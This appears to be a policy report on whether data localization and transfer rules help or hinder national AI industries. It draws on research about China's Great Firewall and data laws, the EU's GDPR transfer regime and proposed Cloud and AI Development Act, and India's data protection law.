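Sun and Trefler conclude that strict data rules halve the effect of AI. But transfer and storage rules account for only 22% of the fall in the full sample and 48% among the large economies, and the rest comes from rules that most people wouldn't call data localization. If only the transfer and storage rules were at their strictest, AI's effect would fall by 12% in the full sample and 28% among the large economies.

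For China, the estimates based on the large economies imply that all the restrictions together reduce the effect of AI by about 38%, and about half of that reduction comes from transfer and storage rules. A foreign app with an average amount of AI would have about half as many Chinese users as it would without them. This figure excludes apps that China blocks entirely.

The estimated effect of AI has since fallen sharply. The newest summary, on Sun's HKU Business School staff page (*Rachel Ruiqi SUN*), covers 28,000 apps and reports that AI triples an app's user base, down from a more than tenfold increase in the 2023 version. Strict data rules still halve the effect. If halving means the same as before, an app that would have tripled its users in an open country gains only about 50% in a strict one.

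The finding that foreign apps do worse where they can't send users' data home supports the first step of the infant-industry argument, but it doesn't establish that Chinese apps improved as a result. Chen (2025), in *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation*, raised nearly the same question, asking whether rules about generating data could shape a country's comparative advantage. Chen also noted that the patent measure may miss AI that developers license or take from open-source projects.

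Chatbots may depend less on local data than the apps in the study did. A video app in 2018 needed viewers' data to learn what each of them liked, so losing access to that data hurt it directly. A language model gets most of its general ability from public text before anyone uses it. Transfer rules would probably weaken it less, although a chatbot that remembers its users and tailors answers to them relies more on their data, as a video app does.

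### What the Great Firewall did for Chinese apps

Sun's study of the Great Firewall also covers domestic companies. Sun matched 268 blocked apps to 2021 usage data and compared the main ones with unblocked apps of the same type from the same country. Chrome's comparison group, for example, included Firefox and Bing. The gap between an app's share in its home country and its share in mainland China was about 11 percentage points larger for blocked apps. In Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, the two groups did not differ significantly, so Chinese-speaking users' tastes are unlikely to be the cause of the larger gap.

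Sun then sorted apps into about 300 narrow categories. Categories where China had blocked at least one main foreign app had about 11 more Chinese apps than other categories, and Chinese apps' market share was about 14 percentage points higher. Those are large differences, since the median category contained 102 apps. But they may exaggerate the effect of blocking, because blocked apps were far more popular than the rest, and popular types of app would attract more Chinese developers anyway.

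To judge whether China gained overall, Sun built a model in which people value both the goods they buy and the time they spend on apps. Without the firewall, foreign companies would take some of the profits that now go to Chinese ones. Sun estimated in 2024 that the firewall raised Chinese real incomes by 1.05% but cut the enjoyment people got from apps by 29%, because they had to use worse ones. The model gives income a weight of 75% and app use 25%, so welfare changes to

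1.0105^0.75 × 0.71^0.25 ≈ 0.925

of what it would otherwise have been, a loss of 7.5%. The firewall also made Chinese apps more alike, reducing the model's measure of product variety by 4.7%.

A revised version of *Blocking the Giants* (Sun, 2026) reversed the sign, estimating that removing the firewall would lower Chinese welfare by 0.146% and raise American welfare by 0.311%. Chinese users would still enjoy better apps, but the profits lost to companies such as Meta would outweigh that benefit. The result evidently depends on how much worse the domestic apps are. With the 2024 income gain and weights, users would have had to lose only about 3% of their enjoyment, not 29%, for the two effects to cancel out.

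Neither estimate fully tests the infant-industry argument. Sun's model compares China with and without the firewall at one point in time, so it leaves out what Chinese companies learned over ten years of protection. It supports the narrower claim that blocking foreign apps moved users and profits to Chinese companies. Those companies could later spend the profits on AI.

### Inventors without Google

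Blocking a search engine also cuts people off from what they would have found with it. Google closed its Chinese search site in 2010, but people in China could still use its other sites, with interruptions, until the government blocked all its services in June 2014. Many expected the block to be temporary. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Zheng and Wang used this sudden change to study innovation.

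Zheng and Wang compared American patents by inventors in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after China blocked Google. Afterwards, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to their own fields than the comparison group did, and their inventions had less economic value. The documents were still online, so Zheng and Wang argue that Google had helped inventors find and understand unfamiliar ideas as well as saving them time.

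AI researchers may have suffered less than these inventors. They tend to know which papers matter, because others in the field announce new results openly and discuss them at once. One colleague with a VPN can then download a paper for everybody. But it is hard for researchers to notice that they are missing ideas from other fields, which is the harm Zheng and Wang describe. That harm comes from website blocking rather than from the data export laws, which don't restrict foreign search results.

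### The laboratories near the frontier

The companies with the most protected data do not appear to have built China's best models, which suggests that the data was not decisive. Baidu had most of China's search queries after Google left, and it released a chatbot in March 2023, months before most Chinese rivals. Tencent runs WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses. Yet in February 2025 both added a model from DeepSeek to their search products. Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek less than two years earlier with money from a hedge fund, and it had no widely used consumer product until its chatbot became popular in January 2025.

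Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, also started in 2023 and had no earlier service to collect data from. It did benefit from the absence of American competitors, because its chatbot gained many users in a market without ChatGPT. Alibaba and ByteDance fit the infant-industry argument better, because both have huge numbers of users and build strong models. Even there the protection was incomplete, since Amazon ran a marketplace in China until 2019 and lost to Alibaba without being blocked for most of that time.

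Other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protected user data | The companies with the most users build the best models | Alibaba and ByteDance fit; DeepSeek, Baidu and Tencent don't |
| Talent | New laboratories can catch up quickly if they hire well | Well, for DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Capital | Laboratories need rich backers more than users | Well; a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek |
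| State support | The companies the state favours lead | Poorly, for the companies chosen in 2017 |
| Open publication | Followers stay months behind and have no need of protected data | Well, but few other countries have kept up |
| Distillation | Followers stay behind the models they copy | The lag fits, but other causes would produce it too |
| Chip controls | China falls further behind, or finds ways to use less computing | Some of both |

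Talent and capital explain the most, especially together. China trains large numbers of engineers, and DeepSeek hired many of its researchers straight from Chinese universities. A start-up with experienced researchers and a few hundred million dollars could buy chips, download public text and train a good model before it had any customers. Europe has strong researchers too but much less venture capital, and its laboratories rank lower.

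State support is harder to judge because it takes so many forms, from research grants to cheap electricity. One direct test is how well the companies that the science ministry chose to lead national AI projects have done. In 2017 it chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and only Alibaba has since become a leader in general-purpose models. General support, such as funding for universities, may have mattered more than picking companies, but if so, it would have worked largely by producing talent.

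Chinese developers studied work that Google and Meta had made public. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017, and Meta later released the weights of its Llama models. Because this work was available to everyone, it can explain why catching up was possible, but not why China caught up when most countries did not.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A developer can send thousands of difficult questions to a leading model, keep the good answers and use them in post-training. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. If distillation mattered a lot, some of the progress that the infant-industry argument credits to users in a protected market came from foreign models instead. Distillation and open publication would each put Chinese models some months behind, which is roughly where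 they are, so we can't tell from the lag how much each contributed.

Any explanation of China's success has to allow for US chip controls, which put its developers at a disadvantage. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first controls, and its engineers redesigned much of the software to make up for the slower links between chips. More user data would not have solved the company's problem, which Liang said that year was access to chips rather than money.

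Protection probably helped these laboratories indirectly. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu gave a generation of engineers experience with very large computer systems, and their profits paid for cloud data centres and investments in start-ups, including Alibaba's investment in Moonshot. Some of those profits would have gone to American companies if Google and Meta had operated freely in China. It is therefore reasonable to think the firewall contributed something, but no one has measured how much. The data export laws came too late to account for the rise of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

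Comparing countries also suggests that strict data transfer rules are not enough to produce developers near the frontier. Of the 71 countries whose rules were at least as strict as the GDPR by 2024, only China has any. China also has a very large market, abundant engineers and a well-funded technology industry, so its case gives little reason to think that a smaller country could get the same result by copying its data laws.

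### Data-transfer law against DeepSeek

Other governments have used their own data laws against Chinese AI. Within days of DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

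The Berlin data protection commissioner relied on transfer rules more directly, concluding in June 2025 that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data would be as well protected in China as in the EU. Because DeepSeek had no EU office to pursue, the commissioner reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, which EU law requires to review such reports. The case depends on the disputed idea that a user typing into a Chinese app is "transferring" data.

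South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. During the app's ten-week suspension in 2025, new users could not download it, but existing users could keep using it. Several governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, banned DeepSeek from official devices on security grounds rather than under data-transfer law. The United States also acted on security grounds when it limited sales of sensitive bulk data to China.

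The number of users DeepSeek lost is uncertain. A complete ban can work. India banned 59 Chinese apps in June 2020, and in Sun's data on 29 of them, market share then fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, about 85% of the median banned app's share before the ban. The measures against DeepSeek were much weaker. Removing an app from a store doesn't close its website, and the Korean suspension was temporary.

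App figures also exclude much of the use of DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download the weights. Microsoft and Amazon were both offering its R1 model on their own clouds within two weeks of its release in January 2025. A German company can run the model on a server in Frankfurt and send nothing to China, so the transfer rules don't apply. DeepSeek receives none of that company's conversations and usually no money from it. Transfer rules can therefore deprive a Chinese developer of foreign users' data while doing little to reduce the use of its models.

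## Have Europe's transfer rules helped or hindered European developers?

Europe's transfer rules have probably done little to help or hinder its AI developers. Most European data can lawfully go to the United States, so American companies seldom lose customers over transfers alone. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, does win business from governments and companies that worry about depending on foreign suppliers. But its models trail the frontier, more because of shortages of capital and computing power than because of data law.

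### How personal data leaves the EU

A European company normally considers the GDPR's three routes for sending personal data abroad in this order:

1. It checks whether the destination has an adequacy decision, as Britain, Japan and South Korea do. The decision for the United States covers only organizations that have joined a scheme called the Data Privacy Framework.
2. Otherwise it uses standard contractual clauses or another approved safeguard. It must also assess whether the destination's laws would let the authorities override those promises, and add protection such as encryption if they would.
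3. If no safeguard is available, it can look for an exception, such as a person's explicit consent after a warning about the risks. Regulators read the exceptions narrowly. A hotel booking in Thailand qualifies, but a daily feed of chatbot conversations doesn't.

These rules apply to European developers as well as foreign ones. If a company in Paris hires people in Kenya to rate its chatbot's answers to French users, and the conversations identify anyone, the company needs the contract and the assessment of Kenyan law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, which must do the same when they send data out of the EU.

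### From Schrems II to the Data Privacy Framework

The United States is on its third adequacy arrangement because the EU's Court of Justice annulled the first two. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, about Facebook's data transfers to America. The court annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020, in the judgment known as Schrems II (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). In Schrems II, the judges objected that American intelligence agencies could collect more European data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent court to complain to. They left standard contracts valid but made exporters responsible for checking the destination country's surveillance laws.

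That check is difficult for AI services because their models normally need unencrypted data. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board found no technical way to protect such data when a supplier processes it in a country whose authorities have excessive access. A hospital sending patients' notes to a model in Virginia would have struggled to follow the board's advice.

Most companies kept transferring data under standard contracts anyway. Meta did, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023, before the suspension deadline, which gave Meta a new legal basis. The framework relies on President Biden's 2022 order, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court for complaints. More than 3,700 organizations had joined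 the framework by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has asked the EU courts to annul the framework. He argues that the review court isn't independent and that American agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The EU's General Court rejected the case in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, and an appeal is pending at the Court of Justice.

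A second threat comes from Trump v. Slaughter, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the adequacy decision refers explicitly to its independence. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. Officials from both sides told a conference in November that the ruling did not endanger the framework. Duball reported on 19 November that Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not yet filed it.

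The two challenges could have different effects. If the court objected only to the trade commission's loss of independence, companies could switch to standard contracts, which other bodies enforce. If it accepted Latombe's arguments about surveillance, the same arguments would undermine the contracts too. American developers would then have a strong reason to run their models in Europe and to stop staff in the United States from accessing European customers' data.

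Europe had no adequacy decision for the United States from July 2020 to July 2023, and European cloud providers did not regain market share in those years. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal discussed below, reports that their share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. The share might have fallen further without Schrems II, and European providers' sales may have grown along with the market. But legal doubt about American suppliers was evidently too weak to win back the customers they had taken.

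### What the TikTok decision demands

In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, including €485 million for unlawful transfers to China. TikTok mostly kept European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open some of it remotely, and the regulator treated that access as a transfer. TikTok had signed standard contracts, and its own assessment of Chinese law identified anti-terrorism, counter-espionage and other laws that departed from European standards. But TikTok had not shown that the data would still be protected to an equivalent level. During the inquiry, it told the regulator that it stored no European data on servers in China, then later discovered that it had stored a limited amount there. The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers, and TikTok appealed.

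An AI developer therefore can't satisfy the rules by storing conversations in Frankfurt alone. If engineers in Hangzhou can open the logs to investigate a fault, the company has to show that Chinese law won't undermine the protection EU law gives the data, which is close to impossible. If the engineers are in San Francisco, the company can rely on the Data Privacy Framework for as long as it remains in force. A developer whose staff, suppliers and machines are all in the EU avoids the problem, which gives European companies a modest advantage.

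Rich foreign companies can reduce that advantage by spending sums that a young developer could not afford. TikTok, for example, has budgeted €12 billion over ten years for a programme that includes European data centres and outside monitoring of who accesses the data.

### Free movement inside the EU

EU law prevents most data localization within the bloc. Under the GDPR, member states cannot use privacy as a reason to restrict the movement of personal data between them. A 2018 regulation bans national rules that require companies to keep non-personal data within the country, unless the rules are justified by public security. A manufacturer can therefore pool machine logs from Poland, Spain and Italy, unless the logs contain trade secrets that a contract requires it to keep where they are.

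The free movement of data within the EU joins 27 national markets into one, which a developer can serve from a single site near Paris. American developers have the same freedom, but it is worth more to a small company. In this respect, European data law probably helps Mistral more than national rules designed to protect local suppliers would.

### Training on Europeans' personal data

The largest privacy disputes over AI in Europe have concerned training, wherever the computers are. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board answered questions from the Irish regulator in Opinion 28/2024, accepting that a developer can sometimes rely on legitimate interest if it has no less intrusive way to achieve its aim. Whether people's rights outweigh that aim depends partly on what they could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect strangers to read the post but not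 to train a model on it. Developers can improve their position by removing names, avoiding sensitive websites and letting people object.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer or, in serious cases, order it to erase the dataset or the model. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. A clinic that adapts an open-weight model would struggle to do this, because most developers publish little about their training data. If an unlawfully trained model is anonymous, however, the training doesn't by itself make later use unlawful.

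The largest test of these rules was Meta's plan, in June 2024, to train models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, with a simpler objection form and without using private messages. A German consumer organization asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta had a legitimate interest, and training could begin four days later.

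The outcome favoured Meta, a large incumbent with years of posts in every European language, over Mistral, which has no social network. Both companies benefit from looser rules on scraping the public web, but looser rules on using a platform's own user data help only companies that have platforms.

Europeans also received several AI products late:

| Product | First release | EU release | Main reason for the delay |
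|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Uncertainty over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms |

Transfer rules caused none of these delays. Italy's regulator also suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, mainly over the lawfulness of its training and the lack of age checks. The delays gave European developers little protection from competition, because ChatGPT was available in nearly all of the EU throughout. They may have hurt European companies that wanted to build on the delayed products.

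The GDPR may put European developers at some disadvantage because it applies to everything a company does with personal data through its European offices. A developer in California with no European customers can train on the same web pages as a European one without having to comply with the GDPR until it starts selling in Europe. The difference shrinks once both serve Europeans, as every leading American developer does.

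### Foreign apps gained after the GDPR

*Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that European apps lost customers at home in Apple's App Store after the GDPR took effect in 2018, which suggests that privacy law did not protect European companies. The researchers recorded the 30 top free apps in 155 countries every day from March 2017 to April 2019 and identified the country where each publisher had its headquarters. They counted an app as native if its publisher was anywhere in the area that the GDPR covers, so a French app in Germany was native.

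A manuscript version, *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, reports that a European country's top 30 contained an average of 9.42 native apps and 18.52 foreign ones before the law took effect. Afterwards it contained 7.74 native and 20.47 foreign apps. The researchers couldn't trace the publishers of the remaining apps.

Foreign apps might have been gaining everywhere, so the researchers compared pairs of countries. Leaving out the controls for each pair, month and country's yearly changes, their equation is

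share = β₁ × (publisher and users in the EU, after the GDPR) + β₂ × (publisher outside, users in the EU, after the GDPR)

β₁ shows that each European country's apps lost about 0.24 percentage points of each European chart. With 30 such countries, that comes to 7.2 points. β₂ shows a gain of about 0.05 points for each of 149 countries outside, or 7.5 points in total. The two figures agree that about 7% of the chart changed hands, roughly two places in 30. Li and colleagues value this at $62 million a year across the EU, a small sum, though it covers only the top 30 free apps.

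The shift does not seem to have happened because compliance work made European publishers' apps worse. Those apps held their places outside Europe, where a worse app should also have lost users. The law also does not seem to have caused the shift by driving European publishers out of the market or discouraging new ones. If it had, the remaining top apps should have become older and their publishers larger, and neither happened. The shift also appeared among 2,242 apps that reached European charts both before and after the law.

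Li and colleagues favour the explanation that the GDPR reassured users about foreign apps. Before 2018 a German user might have trusted a German app with personal data more than an American or Chinese one. The GDPR applied the same rules and fines to all of them, which removed part of the reason to choose the local app. In line with this explanation, the shift was smaller among paid apps, which tend to collect less data, and larger in categories that need a lot of data. It was also greatest in the countries whose people are most sensitive about privacy.

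This evidence is indirect, since the researchers couldn't observe what users thought. Alternatively, European publishers may have earned less from targeted advertising at home and cut their marketing there. They would then have lost places in Europe without their apps becoming worse elsewhere. American and Chinese apps account for a large part of the shift, but it remained statistically significant without them.

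The result may be consistent with Sun and Trefler's finding that strict data rules weaken foreign apps. Their estimates come from differences among many countries, some of which make it hard for foreign companies to send data home. In the EU, the Privacy Shield was still in force in 2018 and 2019, so American publishers could keep sending data home while benefiting from the reassurance that European privacy law gave users.

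Chatbots could follow the same pattern. A European who believes that the GDPR protects conversations with ChatGPT has less reason to try Mistral's chatbot. Ministries and banks worry instead that a foreign government might read their files or cut off the service, and a privacy law that covers all suppliers equally does little to reduce either risk.

### Who buys from European developers

Mistral sells to customers who have that worry. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years, and the British bank HSBC is installing Mistral's models on its own systems. In February 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company's annualized revenue was more than $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier.

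Mistral publishes no figures that separate its customers' motives, so it is hard to tell how much of this revenue comes from concern about sovereignty. Revenue from the armed forces' contract clearly does. HSBC could have chosen other models to run on its own machines, so price and the freedom to adapt the model probably mattered too. CMA CGM, the bank BNP Paribas and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML are both customers and shareholders, so they may have reasons to buy that other companies don't.

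Investors have backed the idea of sovereign European AI. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral describes the round as the largest equity investment a European technology company has ever raised, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026). Samsung, a South Korean company, led the round, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026), so even a company that sells European independence has needed foreign money.

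Mistral remains some way from the frontier. Its open-weight models rank below China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the best closed models by about three months. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* describes how Mistral began as a direct competitor of OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked computing power and funding, and now specializes in sovereignty.

Germany's Aleph Alpha took a similar course earlier. It sold sovereign AI to public bodies, including the state government of Baden-Württemberg, but its public customers did not bring in enough money for it to keep up. In 2024 it stopped competing to build the largest models and concentrated on software that helps organizations use AI. Black Forest Labs, another German company, makes image models that compete with the best. Its customers include Meta, which reportedly agreed to pay it $140 million. As an American company,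 Meta is very unlikely to have chosen it for reasons of European sovereignty.

### Capital, computing power and electricity

Mistral's €3 billion funding round would pay for roughly one frontier training run at the $3.3 billion estimated earlier for late 2026, leaving little for salaries, experiments or serving customers. Lighter privacy rules would not make up the shortfall, since savings of €20 million a year, for example, would take 150 years to match the amount raised.

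Computing power is also short. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a 44-megawatt site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer chips. The $3.3 billion estimate assumed a training run of 1.65 billion hours on an older chip. Even if each new chip were five times as fast, the whole site would need about 2.7 years to complete that run. Mistral can rent more chips and is building elsewhere, but the leading American developers have access to far larger sites.

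Electricity costs more in Europe than in the United States, but the higher price adds only moderately to the cost of training. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, then paying 8 cents more per kilowatt-hour in Europe adds 12 cents an hour, or 6%. Getting connected to the grid may be a greater obstacle, because a developer that waits several years for power falls behind even if the power is cheap.

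Data rules have some effect on these shortages. Jia and colleagues measured a fall in venture deals after the GDPR, which probably left European start-ups with less capital. But Europe's lack of large funds has older causes, including fragmented stock markets and pension funds that invest little in start-ups. Mistral has also raised billions while subject to the full GDPR. Privacy law may well have discouraged some smaller AI companies, but it can't explain most of the gap between Mistral and OpenAI.

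### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission expects it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. For AI, the original proposal would state in law that developers can rely on legitimate interest, and would let small amounts of sensitive data remain in a training set if the developer had tried to remove them. That exemption would ease the problem Hacker identified with health and religious information in web text.

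Member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data but kept provisions on AI training (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Their version allows training on sensitive data with safeguards and clarifies the legal ground for using other personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes it as opening up personal data for AI at the expense of privacy. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that campaigners call the training provision a blanket permission and that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. Negotiations on the final text can't begin until Parliament settles its own position.

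The Omnibus would leave the GDPR's system of adequacy decisions, contracts and exceptions in place. The rejected definition of personal data might have made transfers easier indirectly. A laboratory abroad that received coded hospital records and could not identify the patients could have argued more easily that it held no personal data. That argument remains harder to make under the Council's version. The Omnibus would also keep the ban on localizing non-personal data but move it into the Data Act.

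The training provisions would give legal certainty to European developers and to every foreign developer that serves Europeans. Companies with many users would gain the most, as in the dispute over Meta's posts.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

A second proposal concerns public purchasing and comes much closer to localization. The Commission published the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out:

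| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too, a security certificate, and barriers against foreign access and sanctions | Probably, through a separate sovereign cloud |
| 3 | European ownership and control, unless the Commission approves the owner's home country | Only with that approval |
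| 4 | European control of the company and its software, with no exception for approved countries | No |

Nearly every public purchase would have to meet at least level 1. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that this means storing and processing the data on infrastructure in the EU. For public bodies, the Act would therefore be a data localization law, but one that treats the whole EU as a single territory, so a town hall in Portugal could use a data centre in Finland.

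Level 3 also uses the GDPR's transfer rules. To approve a foreign country, the Commission would have to find that the country has an adequacy decision, can't force cloud companies to disrupt their services, and keeps its market open to European providers. If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework, the United States would fail the first condition. It may fail the second anyway, because American sanctions can require companies to stop serving a customer.

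Public bodies would also have to award points for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology supply chain. The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. A European supplier that earned all 15 could beat a rival that earned none, despite scoring up to 14 points lower on price and quality. Member states would also aim to direct a quarter of their cloud and AI spending to innovative small and medium-sized companies. These preferences could bring Mistral or a local cloud provider more public contracts, though foreign-owned companies with large European research operations would earn some of the same points.

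Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion doubt that the Act would change much. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they calculate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, where any American cloud with European data centres can compete. They also found that the proposal restricts foreign companies' use of data generated by the service to train AI, but doesn't clearly cover all customer data or stop a provider from training on it inside the EU. A large cloud company might therefore improve its models with records that the localization rule had brought to its European servers. Warso and Irion want providers to be required to get the public body's explicit permission.

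The European Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Each country would designate at least one zone where permits take no more than 12 months. Tripling capacity in six years means growth of about 20% a year, while the computing used for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. Better chips supply part of that increase, but Europe could still meet its target and fall further behind.

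The proposal could change considerably before it becomes law. Members of the European Parliament want it to reduce dependence on foreign clouds and help European technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. It reports that several European organizations support the proposal, while other organizations, mostly non-European, object to it as discriminatory.

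## Would keeping data in India build an Indian AI industry?

Keeping more data in India would probably do little to create Indian AI developers, since storing a hospital's records on a server in Mumbai doesn't let a start-up in Bengaluru train on them. India has had a strict localization rule for payment data since 2018, yet two American-owned companies handle most of the payments that Indians make through apps. Indian developers have built their language models using public text, foreign open-weight models and subsidized chips. In October 2026 the government published a draft plan that would address access directly, by letting developers train on data that stays with its holder.

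### From compulsory copies to a blacklist

On 6 April 2018, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave companies that run payment systems six months to start storing the full details of every transaction only in India, so that supervisors could always examine them. Companies may also keep a copy abroad if part of the transaction took place there. In June 2019 the bank clarified that companies could process payments in other countries if they deleted the data there and returned it to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. The order is therefore a little milder than a complete ban on exporting payment data.

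A government committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, made a much broader case for localization in July 2018. It argued that police would get evidence faster, that India would depend less on undersea cables, and that foreign governments would find it harder to spy on Indians. It also argued that localization would provide a foundation for AI, because developers need data and computers, and companies that had to process Indian data in India would have to build the computers there. The committee's draft bill required companies to keep at least one copy of all personal data in India and to process "critical" personal data only there. Rama Vedashree, a committee member who headed an industry body for data security, dissented from the localization requirements.

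The argument that keeping data in India would build an Indian AI industry left out how Indian developers would get access to the data. If Amazon had to keep its Indian customers' records in Hyderabad, the records and the servers would still belong to Amazon. An Indian developer would gain only if Amazon agreed to share the data, or if the rule drove Amazon away and its customers moved to an Indian company that shared its data.

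Later drafts were less strict. A 2019 bill limited the copying requirement to sensitive personal data. The government withdrew it in August 2022 after a parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments. In August 2023, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which lets companies send personal data to any country the government hasn't blacklisted but leaves stricter industry rules in force, including the payments order.

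### A localization power that nobody is subject to yet

The government kept the option of localizing data later, as JSA's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), a guide from an Indian law firm, explains. The government can designate a "data fiduciary", a company that decides why and how to use personal data, as "significant" if, for example, it handles a lot of personal data or especially sensitive data. On a committee's advice, the government can then specify personal data that these companies must not send out of India. It could therefore impose localization on the largest companies without going back to Parliament.

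The Rules take effect in three phases:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies that help people give, review and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | The main duties, including those of significant data fiduciaries |

By early September 2026, the government had not blacklisted any country or designated any significant data fiduciaries, according to *DPDP Act And AI* (Chauhan, 2026). The localization power has no effect until the government designates some. The Data Protection Board, the enforcement body, still had no chair or members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Companies must register with the Board to become consent managers, and IANS's *Personal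 data protection* (2026) reported that day that they could now apply.

Chauhan considers financial companies likely candidates for designation. If the government designated a large bank and then required it to keep its customer data in India, the bank would need AI suppliers that could run their models in India. OpenAI and Amazon already can, so the immediate gain for Indian developers would be small.

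### Public web pages and private conversations

The Act doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else was legally required to publish. In *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework*, Kazia and Kittane (2026) conclude that developers can train on text from public web pages and social media profiles without falling under the Act. They suggest this could give AI training in India a competitive edge.

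That reading is probably too broad. If a newspaper reports a cricketer's injury, or someone posts about a friend's illness, the person concerned didn't publish the information and the law didn't require anyone else to. Scraped web pages contain plenty of such information. The exemption is still far more generous than the GDPR's treatment of web text, but it doesn't favour Indian developers over foreign ones, because a company in California can copy the same pages under it. Copyright law also applies to both Indian and foreign developers, and the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over the use of its articles.

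The Act is stricter about data that isn't public. It has no general "legitimate interest" ground like the GDPR's, so a company needs either consent or one of a short list of permitted uses. Kazia and Kittane explain that a chatbot can answer a prompt without separate consent, because the user volunteered the information for that purpose. Training the next model on the conversation is a different purpose and would probably need consent. Google or Meta can ask hundreds of millions of Indians for that consent in apps they already use, which a new developer can't do.

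### What the Economic Survey proposes

*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey, published in January 2026, warns that rigid data localization could undermine innovation. It recommends letting data leave the country while giving Indian regulators a say in what happens to it afterwards. The government hasn't turned these proposals into law.

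| Proposal | What a large developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Traceable processing | Keep Indian personal data open to audit wherever the processing happens, and obey orders to delete data, retrain a model or suspend its use |
| Copies in India | Keep up-to-date copies of the relevant datasets and "derived artefacts" in India, with no duty to process them there |
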